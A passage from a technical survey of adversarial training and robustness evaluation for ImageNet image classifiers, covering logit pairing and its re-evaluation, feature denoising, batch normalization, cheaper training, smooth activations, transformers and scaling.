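| Half clean images, half PGD examples | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% |

After ensemble adversarial training, the network classified only about 1.3% of images correctly under white-box attack. Its accuracy was 47.1% under the strongest transfer attack in the same paper, so nearly all of its robustness depended on the attacker not having the weights. It did slightly worse than single-step training on top-1 accuracy and slightly better on top-5, so the two are best treated as tied. The white-box attacks were also targeted, which makes them easier to defend against than untargeted ones.

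### How logit pairing works

The fourth row of the table is a variant of PGD adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues found that they got better results by adding the loss on clean images to the formula of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss. Let $f(x)$ be the network's logits for an image $x$, and let $\tilde x$ be the altered copy of that image. With $J$ as the ordinary adversarial training loss on a batch of $m$ pairs, the new loss is

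$$J(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the network scores a clean photograph 9 for "terrier" and 2 for "teapot", and scores the altered copy 6 and 5. It answers "terrier" both times, but the pair still adds $(9-6)^2+(2-5)^2=18$ to the sum.

Adversarial training gives an image of a cat and its altered copy the same label, but nothing in the loss marks the copy as closer to its original than to any other cat image. Kannan and colleagues hoped that the extra term would push the network towards features that matter, such as the position of the ears. Training took about six days on 53 machines, three of them backups, with one P100 graphics card each. Accuracy on unaltered images was 72%, compared with about 78% for an ordinary Inception v3.

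Logit pairing's reported gains in white-box accuracy over mixed PGD training were 3.2 points on MNIST, 2.5 points on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and 24 points on ImageNet. Such a large ImageNet gain from one extra term was a warning sign, and it needed a much harder test than ten gradient steps.

### A thousand steps instead of ten

Engstrom and colleagues started from the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had published and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. Their own PGD attack, with up to 1,000 steps, lowered it to the 0.6% mentioned earlier.

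At 16/255, the attack made the logit-paired network produce the chosen label for 98.6% of images. Another 0.8% presumably got a different wrong label. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network does about as badly at this perturbation size. The attack needed more steps on the logit-paired network, but someone who has the weights can easily run them.

Kannan and colleagues pointed out that their published figures did not come from the network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. That network's training also differed from the method Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend, which adds pairing to mixed PGD training. According to *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), the attacked network learned to classify from clean images only, and altered images entered its training only through the pairing term.

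The re-test shows that the released network is not robust, but it leaves the 27.9% figure unverified. Outsiders couldn't check that figure without the weights, so it is a poor baseline whether or not it is correct.

(Readers who compare the two papers may also trip over a figure. Engstrom and colleagues list a claimed accuracy of 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. In the original table, 1.5% belongs to single-step training, and the PGD variant has 3.9%.)

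Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the training objective. Kannan and colleagues trained on targeted examples, which lower the loss for a chosen wrong label. Mądry and colleagues had defined the objective using the change that most raises the loss for the correct label. A targeted training attack may find a different change and miss this worst case.

### Why logit pairing slows gradient attacks

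Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that logit pairing can create many local peaks. PGD can then stop at a low peak and miss a much higher one unless the tester uses larger steps or many random starting points.

A likely reason for the peaks is the same loophole that undermines single-step training. An attack on the network being trained produces the altered image $\tilde x$, so training can reduce the penalty either by making the network robust or by making that attack stop early. Mosbach and colleagues measured the distorted loss surface but did not test this explanation.

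They did test the remedy, and the table shows their results on Tiny ImageNet at a budget of 16 levels, with random target classes and 1,000 test images. Kannan and colleagues had released the first network, which was trained on full ImageNet and then on Tiny ImageNet. The earlier training helps to explain its much higher clean accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues trained the other four from scratch.

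| Training | Clean | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released logit-paired network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half PGD examples | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half PGD examples, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| All PGD examples | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| All PGD examples, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

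Of the five networks, the released one ranks first under the weakest attack, by more than five points, and last under the strongest. Anyone who ran only the standard ten-step test would have chosen the least robust network. The two 400-step attacks also use steps twice as large.

Pairing may still help. When added to training on an even mix of clean and adversarial images, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack by about four points. When added to fully adversarial training, it raised that accuracy by only 0.2 points, well within sampling error, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the larger gain reflects real robustness or only a loss that is harder for attacks to maximize.

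Variants of the method that need less computation did worse. Logit squeezing, which only penalizes large logits, seemed to give 70.6% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with default settings. Running PGD with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random starts cut that to 5.0%.

### PGD training that held up

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, December 2018) reported a much stronger result. Xie and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on PGD examples that changed each pixel by up to 16 intensity levels, and attacked them with up to 2,000 steps. The paper proposes a new building block for networks, but its plain PGD-trained baseline is at least as important here.

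Xie and colleagues trained the baseline networks only on images altered by a 30-step targeted PGD attack, with a random target class for each image. The attack started from a random point within the budget in 80% of batches and from the original image in the rest. With 30 attack steps per update, this takes about 31 times the computation of ordinary training. On 128 V100 graphics cards, with 4,096 images per update, training took 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152.

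The building block addresses a problem inside the network. A change too small to notice in the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, until the network's internal features show strong activity in parts of the picture that contain nothing relevant. The best version of the block replaces the feature $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j}w(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

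The weight $w$ depends on how the two features relate, and $C(x)$ normalizes the weights. Averaging suppresses noise but can blur useful detail. The block therefore passes the average through a small learned layer and adds the result back to the original features. Without the learned layer, accuracy against a 100-step attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the addition, the network failed to train.

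| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, PGD-trained | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, PGD-trained, four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The smaller ResNet-101 baseline had 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack. An ordinary ResNet-152 has 78.9% clean accuracy, so PGD training at this budget lowers clean accuracy by more than 16 points.

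Longer attacks also lower these networks' accuracy, but the losses level off. The network with denoising blocks lost 10.2 points between 10 and 100 steps and only 2.9 more between 100 and 2,000. By contrast, the released logit-paired network had no accuracy left after 1,000 steps. Accuracy that levels off well above zero doesn't prove robustness, but it does rule out the simple failure that Engstrom and colleagues found in the logit-paired network.

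Denoising blocks add about three points of accuracy against both 10-step and 2,000-step attacks, so the gain isn't limited to short attacks. They also add three points on clean images. The blocks may therefore make a PGD-trained network a better classifier in general, which may partly explain the extra accuracy under attack. Networks with ordinary training gain almost nothing from them. Xie and colleagues found that denoising blocks worked better than other additions of similar size, so extra parameters probably don't explain the gain.

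PGD training also protected against attackers who didn't have the network's weights. Xie and colleagues took the five best attacks from the 2017 competition, doubled the allowed change per pixel value to 32 levels, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. Their plain PGD-trained ResNet-152 baseline scored 43.1%, while the winning defence from 2017 scored 0.04%.

All the white-box figures above are for targeted attacks at 16 levels, so they don't compare with untargeted figures at 4/255.

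### Why did PGD training work this time?

Kannan and colleagues obtained 3.9% accuracy with PGD training on ImageNet, and within a year Xie and colleagues obtained 49.7% with their smaller baseline. Both results are for ten-step targeted attacks that change each pixel by up to 16 levels. The 3.9% is the worst result over eight attacks, but this difference in testing can't explain the 46-point gap. Xie and colleagues also tried other attacks and found PGD the strongest.

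The two groups differed in almost everything else:

| | Kannan and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception v3 | ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 |
| Training images | Clean and adversarial | Adversarial only |
| Images per update | 1,600 | 4,096 |
| Optimizer | RMSProp | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Hardware | 50 P100 cards, plus 3 backups | 128 V100 cards |
| Time | About 6 days | 38 to 52 hours |

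Xie and colleagues compared different denoising blocks but did not vary the training recipe to see which parts of it mattered. They describe their comparison with logit pairing as a comparison of whole systems. Other experiments provide some evidence about which parts mattered.

The choice of network probably isn't the main cause. When Kannan and colleagues applied logit pairing to ResNet-101 instead of Inception v3, white-box accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.2%. This is indirect evidence, since they did not compare the two networks under PGD training without pairing.

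If ImageNet behaves like Tiny ImageNet, removing the clean images from training cannot explain a 46-point gap that was already visible at ten steps. This is still a more attractive explanation, and Engstrom and colleagues had already criticized logit pairing for keeping clean images. But in the Tiny ImageNet results above, the network trained on half PGD examples and the one trained entirely on them were practically tied under the ten-step attack, at 25.1% and 25.5%. Training only on PGD examples helped more under the strongest attack, where it raised accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%.

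A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the failure well either. Fifty P100 cards running for six days come to 7,200 card-hours, compared with about 4,900 for the ResNet-101 baseline. The baseline ran on V100s, which are considerably faster, so it may have used more computation, but hardly enough to explain its success by itself.

The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the number of attack steps during training, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and mistakes. Xie and colleagues trained against 30 steps, three times as many as Kannan and colleagues used even for testing. I would normally take such a large gap to mean that the first run went wrong. The 25.1% that half-and-half training reached on Tiny ImageNet supports this, although that dataset is easier. None of the papers tested this explanation, so it remains a conjecture.

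Whatever caused the 3.9% result, a new defence that beats it has outperformed only one unsuccessful attempt at PGD training on ImageNet. That is little evidence of how the defence compares with PGD training done well. Later experiments that change one part of the training recipe at a time give a better idea of what doing it well requires.

### The three defences under the same attacks

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) removed many of these differences in testing by running the same attacks on all the released networks they studied, including attacks that the original developers had never claimed to withstand. Four of the eight ImageNet networks are most relevant here.

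| Defence | Network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Inception v3 | 78.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Inception v3 | 73.5% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ResNet-50 | 49.0% |
| PGD training with feature denoising | ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 64.3% |

The logit-paired network's clean accuracy is 23 points below the 72% that Kannan and colleagues reported, which fits their statement that the released networks were not the ones in the paper.

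Dong and colleagues ran three untargeted white-box attacks on 1,000 random validation images: FGSM, an iterated version of it, and the momentum attack. The PGD-trained network with feature denoising was clearly the most robust of the eight. This is useful confirmation, because Xie and colleagues had trained and tested it only against targeted attacks. The other four defences compressed, simplified or randomized the image before classifying it, so Dong and colleagues adapted the attacks by approximating or averaging the gradients where necessary.

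They credit PGD training for the result. The comparison alone can't prove this, because the winning network was also larger than its rivals and had denoising blocks. But Xie and colleagues had found that the blocks added about three points, so most of the advantage must have another source, and PGD training is by far the most likely one.

The number of attack steps probably made the logit-paired network look more robust than it is. According to Dong and colleagues' appendix, the iterated white-box attacks behind the accuracy-against-budget curves took 20 steps at each budget. Engstrom and colleagues had found that 20 steps were too few for the attack in the released code.

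The ranking of defences also depended on what the attacker knew. Against attackers who could only send queries, the two randomized defences had the highest accuracy in most cases. Their outputs vary from one query to the next, which makes it hard to estimate a gradient or search for a decision boundary. Dong and colleagues expect better query attacks to overcome this. In their preprint, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, they cautioned that new results might overturn any of their findings.

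### Why accuracy curves cross

Dong and colleagues present their results mainly as curves of accuracy against budget. For each image $x_i$, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, with $d_i=0$ if the network already gets the unaltered image wrong. The accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of the $N$ images that need a larger change than that:

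$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[d_i>\varepsilon\big]$$

The curve starts at clean accuracy and can only fall. How fast it falls depends on how the distances are spread, and two networks can have very different spreads. Take ten images and two invented networks, with distances in pixel levels:

- Network A: 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7
- Network B: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 9, 12, 15, 20

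| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 80% | 60% |
| 4 levels | 60% | 50% |
| 8 levels | 0% | 40% |
| 16 levels | 0% | 10% |

Network A classifies more images correctly than network B, but all with a small margin. Network B misclassifies some of those images but has larger margins on the rest. Testing only at a budget of 4 levels would show A to be more robust and testing only at 16 would show B to be, and each result would be correct for the budget tested.

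The released ImageNet networks show the same pattern. Without an attack, the ensemble-trained network has higher accuracy than the feature-denoising network, 73.5% to 64.3%. Under white-box attacks at 16/255, the feature-denoising network is far ahead, so the two accuracy curves must cross at some smaller perturbation size. This crossing is unsurprising because the ensemble-trained network has hardly any white-box robustness.

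It is more troublesome when two PGD-style defences change rank as the attack budget grows. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues compared the network of Mądry and colleagues with TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training. TRADES was more accurate under white-box attacks at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Both budgets are well above the 8/255 or so used to train the networks, so a user who cares only about the training range could still prefer TRADES.

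The ranking of newer networks also depends on the attack budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked ten ImageNet defences at different $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and every one of them moved by at least two places when the budget changed from the one RobustBench uses. They propose to rank defences by the gap between each network's accuracy curve and the best accuracy any network in the group reaches at each budget, added up over the whole range. This avoids picking one budget, but a single score still has to combine small and large budgets, and someone who needs protection at 4/255 will learn more from the curve itself.

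A full curve can also expose a bad attack. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to extend the curve until accuracy reaches 0%. With a budget of 128 levels, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, so if a defence still seems accurate at that budget, the tester's attack has missed changes that would succeed. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives the whole curve in one run, because the tester can sort the images by distance. PGD works at a fixed budget, so the tester has to search for the smallest successful budget for each image.

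Dong and colleagues recommend a second curve that plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They regard a defence that takes 100 steps to break as more resistant than one that takes 10, even if both end at zero accuracy. This distinction is reasonable for query attacks, where each query may cost money or attract attention, but much less reasonable for an attacker who has the weights.

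More importantly, this curve shows whether an attack has finished. Xie and colleagues won a 2018 competition with a larger network that had denoising blocks throughout. Under a ten-step white-box attack, that network scored 56.0%, marginally better than their ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks, which scored 55.7%. Under 100 steps, it scored 40.4% and the ResNet-152 scored 45.5%.

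## Controlled training experiments: what raises robustness on ImageNet

The failed and successful attempts at PGD training on ImageNet differed in almost every setting, so comparing them doesn't show which settings matter. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) started from the successful recipe and changed one setting at a time. They kept the early papers' random target classes and large perturbation budget of 16 pixel levels, and tested each network with up to 2,000 steps of PGD. Most of their experiments used ResNet-152 and a 30-step training attack.

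### Clean images and batch normalization

In the first experiment, every batch contained adversarial images and some share of their clean originals.

| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
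| None | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

A ten-step attack would favor keeping all the clean images in training, because that network is more accurate than the last one on both clean and attacked images. Under a 2,000-step attack, it has only about half the last network's robust accuracy. The trend isn't smooth (60% is the worst row), but the gap between the first and last rows is far too large to be noise.

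Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images give clearly different means and variances, so statistics computed on a mixture fit neither well. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) shows the same mismatch in a much smaller ResNet-26.

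They tested this explanation by keeping all the clean images and changing only the normalization. With separate statistics for clean and adversarial images, robust accuracy rose from 20.9% to 38.3%. With group normalization, which computes statistics separately for each image, it rose to 39.0%.

With separate statistics for clean and adversarial images, the network reaches 79.3% on clean images using the clean set and 38.3% under attack using the adversarial set. These figures can overstate the benefit, because nobody can tell the network which kind of image is coming. If it uses the adversarial set throughout, its clean accuracy is 64.4%. Group normalization gives a better result for a single network, with 67.5% clean accuracy, which is 5.2 points more than training on adversarial images alone, at practically the same robustness.

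Another change requires no extra computation. Batch normalization uses each batch's statistics during training but stored averages during testing, and the two don't fully converge under adversarial training. When Xie and Yuille trained on adversarial images alone and switched to the stored averages for the last ten epochs, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2% and clean accuracy barely changed.

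These gains may not carry over to current benchmarks. At a budget of 8/255, networks trained on mixed batches with ordinary batch normalization already withstood strong attacks. Xie and Yuille suggest that smaller perturbations leave clean and adversarial images more alike. If so, mixing them should cause even less trouble at the 4/255 budget used in current benchmarks.

### How many attack steps training needs

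Xie and Yuille also varied the length of the training attack. The robust accuracies below are again for 2,000-step PGD at 16 levels.

| Training attack | Adversarial only: clean | Adversarial only: robust | Mixed: clean | Mixed: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 62.3% | 39.2% | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| 20 steps | 62.5% | 38.2% | 78.4% | 13.6% |
| 10 steps | 66.0% | 36.8% | 78.4% | 3.2% |
| 5 steps | 67.0% | 35.9% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

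When networks trained only on adversarial images, reducing the attack from 30 steps to five lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points and raised clean accuracy by 4.7 points. It also cut computation from about 31 times that of ordinary training to about six times. With mixed batches and ordinary batch normalization, the same reduction in steps removed all the robustness.

The number of attack steps used in training also explains much of the weakness of adversarial logit pairing. Using roughly the original settings, Xie and Yuille trained a logit-paired network that had 38.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 2.1% under 2,000-step PGD. They then changed the optimizer, learning rate, network and number of GPUs in turn, and accuracy under the 2,000-step attack stayed between 0.7% and 3.3%. Increasing the training attack from ten steps to 30 raised that accuracy to 23.0%.

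None of this explains the 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues reported for their mixed PGD training, because their test attacks used at most ten steps. Xie and Yuille's closest equivalent, mixed batches with a ten-step training attack, scored 56.6% under ten-step PGD. Batch size is also an unlikely explanation, since adversarial-only training with sizes from 512 to 8,192 gave robust accuracies between 41.9% and 43.3%. The conjecture that something went wrong in the original run therefore looks stronger, though Xie and Yuille did not repeat that run on Inception v3.

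### Deeper and wider networks

Ordinary ImageNet training gains little from making an already deep ResNet deeper. Adversarial training gains more. These networks all trained on adversarial images alone, with the stored averages in the last ten epochs:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2,000 steps, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
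| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

(The running text of the paper gives 68.7% clean accuracy for ResNet-638, which doesn't match its own full table of results.)

Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same change in ordinary training added 0.5 points of clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille take this as a sign that networks of the usual depth are too small to fit adversarial images. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, which fits that reading. But the gains are modest, since roughly four times as many layers added 4.5 points.

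Width also raises robustness. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained a family of ResNets for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* to find out whether robust networks make better starting points for other image tasks. They released the weights, and these networks became common baselines for robustness itself.

They trained every network for 90 epochs using stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 512. The training attack always took three steps, each two thirds the size of the perturbation budget. Because the recipe was the same for every network and budget, the clean accuracies below can be compared directly.

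| Network | Ordinary training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 63.5% | 52.5% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 60.8% |

Wide ResNet-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with layers twice as wide. The extra width adds 1.2 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training and about 4.5 points in adversarial training at 4/255. Adversarial training at that budget lowers clean accuracy by 17 points for ResNet-18, 12 for ResNet-50 and less than 9 for the wide network.

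*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports AutoAttack results at 4/255 on 5,000 images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2. The ResNet-50 has 64.0% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy, and the Wide ResNet-50-2 has 68.5% and 38.1%. These are probably Salman and colleagues' networks, since the clean accuracies nearly match those in the last table.

### Reusing gradients to save computation

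Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, introduced the "free" training with which Wong and colleagues later compared their own method. For each batch of images $x$ with labels $y$, it repeats the following pair of updates $m$ times, with one backward pass supplying both gradients:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\big(\delta+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

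Here $\tau$ is the learning rate, and both gradients use the values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ from before either update. The first line improves the network, and the second strengthens the attack for the next repeat. Each new batch starts with the $\delta$ left over from the previous one. The number of epochs is divided by $m$, so the total number of weight updates stays the same.

The saving has a price. Each attack step uses the gradient of a network that has since changed, and the network sees the same few images several times in a row. Shafahi and colleagues measured how the number of repeats affects a ResNet-50 at a budget of 2/255:

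| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| $m=2$ | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| $m=4$ | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| $m=6$ | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| $m=8$ | 58.1% | 40.0% |

Beyond four repeats, the network got worse on both counts.

They then compared the method with ordinary PGD training at 4/255, using a two-step training attack and otherwise identical settings. They estimated the last training time at 2.4 times that of the ResNet-50 run.

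| Training and network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused gradients, ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 50 hours |
| Two-step PGD, ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 174 hours |
| Reused gradients, ResNet-152 | 64.4% | 36.0% | About 120 hours |

The PGD-trained network leads Shafahi and colleagues' network by about 4 points on clean images and 4.5 under attack, though they call it "only slightly" better. Their method needed a network with three times as many layers to catch up. On CIFAR-10 it had matched seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time, so the gap seems to come with the harder dataset.

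The method was still important because it made it possible to train robust ImageNet networks on one machine with four graphics cards. But it is too easy to beat as a baseline. A new defence that beats a ResNet-50 trained this way by four points may be no better than two-step PGD training.

### Smooth activation functions

The largest gain from a single small change came from changing the activation function, the nonlinear function a network applies to its internal values between layers. Most ResNets use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected that this jump hurts adversarial training in particular, because such training uses gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights.

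They tested the idea with a smooth substitute called parametric softplus:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With $\alpha=10$, the value they used, the slope is 0.27 at $x=-0.1$ and 0.73 at $x=0.1$, where ReLU has slopes of 0 and 1.

In their first experiment, Xie and colleagues always computed the network's outputs with ReLU and replaced only ReLU's slope, either in the training attack, in the weight update or in both. They trained ResNet-50 with a single-step attack from a random start, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and tested it with 200 steps of PGD.

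| Smooth slope used in | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The better attack produced harder training images, which slightly lowered clean accuracy, while the better weight update improved both clean accuracy and robustness. All four networks have the same architecture at test time, so the improvement must come from training.

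Putting parametric softplus into the network itself raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. SiLU, defined as $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$, did best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy. That is 9.3 points more robustness than ReLU for about the same computation. Adding a second step to the training attack gained only 0.6 points for the ReLU network. Doubling the epochs gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy but lost 1.8 points of robustness.

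SiLU also differs from ReLU in responding to negative values, so the gain might have come from that instead of smoothness. Xie and colleagues ruled this out with a smooth function that stays at zero for all negative values, which still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested the reverse by gradually adding a kink to ELU, a smooth function. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2%, while a version that stayed smooth at the same setting lost only half a point.

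The SiLU network behaved as one would expect of a network with usable gradients, which is evidence against gradient masking. Its accuracy levelled off under longer attacks, at 42.7% after 50 steps and 42.3% after 200, and an attack with a budget of 16 levels defeated it completely. The ImageNet figures are probably somewhat too high, however, because they come from PGD rather than AutoAttack.

The choice of activation function doesn't transfer reliably from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues did use AutoAttack, softplus and two other smooth functions gained between 0.7 and 2.3 points over ReLU, but SiLU and ELU made the network clearly worse. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of CIFAR-10 training to its settings, but they don't settle the question.

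They also repeated the comparison on larger networks. The largest network below is deeper and wider than ResNet-50 and takes images 380 pixels across instead of 224.

| Network | ReLU | SiLU | Gain from SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 points |
| ResNeXt-152, 380 pixels | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 points |

The gain from SiLU shrinks by almost half between the smallest and the largest network. Architecture changes partly correct the same weakness, so combining them adds less than the sum of their separate gains. A nine-point gain reported on ResNet-50 doesn't show that a network in current use would gain as much.

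Increasing the image size alone from 224 to 380 pixels also raised the SiLU ResNet-50's robustness from 42.3% to 44.1%, even though the attacker could then change nearly three times as many pixels.

Xie and colleagues' final model, a very large convolutional network called EfficientNet-L1, reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, compared with 72.7% and 47.0% for the previous best they cite. They attribute most of the improvement to a better activation function and a stronger architecture. Training improvements, including stronger augmentation, a longer schedule and weight averaging, together added only 0.6 percentage points of robust accuracy to the same network.

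### Transformers, stems and pre-training

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to learn which patches to relate to each other. Their usual training recipe relies on heavy augmentation, which blends pairs of images, pastes parts of one into another, distorts colours and shapes, and erases random rectangles. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal asked how much of this recipe suits adversarial training.

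They first compared three transformers, DeiT, CaiT and XCiT, each of which builds on the one before. CaiT, which changes how the network gathers information for its final answer, did better under adversarial training than DeiT. XCiT, which also changes how attention works, did better still, so they used it for the rest of their experiments. Describing a baseline only as "a transformer" is therefore not precise enough.

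Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that heavy augmentation raises robustness, especially with longer training, if the network starts from strong weights produced by ordinary training. Starting from such weights also improved robustness by itself. The augmentation result conflicts with the light recipe paper's, but both may be right, since whether augmentation helps seems to depend on the starting weights.

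Singh and colleagues also tested the stem, the first part of the network. Transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, normally shrink the image sharply in a single layer. A convolutional stem shrinks it gradually over several layers. All four networks below were trained with a two-step attack at 4/255, and their robust accuracies are for the same budget.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
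|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% |

The convolutional network leads the transformer by 4.6 points of robust accuracy with the usual stem, but by only 1.4 points with the new one. Comparing only the standard versions would therefore overstate the advantage of convolutional networks, since most of it comes from the first few layers.

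Singh and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a network's robust accuracy rose when they tested it on larger images than it was trained on, though the gains shrank at very high resolutions. Two papers that test the same weights at different image sizes can therefore report different robustness.

### A comparison across architectures

ARES, a benchmark by Liu, Dong and others, includes several kinds of adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four of them to study whether robust networks categorize images as people do. They also confirmed the ARES accuracy figures on the same 1,000 images. All four networks were trained with three-step PGD at 4/255.

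| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Swin-L, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, leads ResNet-101 by 20 points under AutoAttack. The lead can't all be credited to the architecture, because Swin-L has more than four times as many parameters and, as Reznik and colleagues point out, the ResNet was trained on a shorter schedule. The other three models trained for 300 epochs with a different optimizer and stronger augmentation.

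The comparison among those three is fairer. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have almost the same number of parameters and differ by 2.2 points, which is too small a gap to rank them with 1,000 images. ViT-B is less than half their size and scores more than ten points lower than both. Size may well matter more than the choice between convolution and attention, although the designs also differ in other ways.

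The table also shows that testing with PGD alone can distort a comparison. AutoAttack lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 4.3 points more than PGD did, but the difference was only 1.6 points for each of the two largest networks. PGD alone would therefore have understated the large networks' lead over the ResNet by nearly three points.

### More data and more compute

Larger networks trained for longer do better in nearly all of these experiments, but none of the experiments varies the amount of training data alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) examines model size, data and compute together.

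*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of data in a different setting. It tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, nearly all without adversarial training. The attacks included masks, colour changes and image corruptions, and were not limited to small pixel changes. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in attack success, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points.

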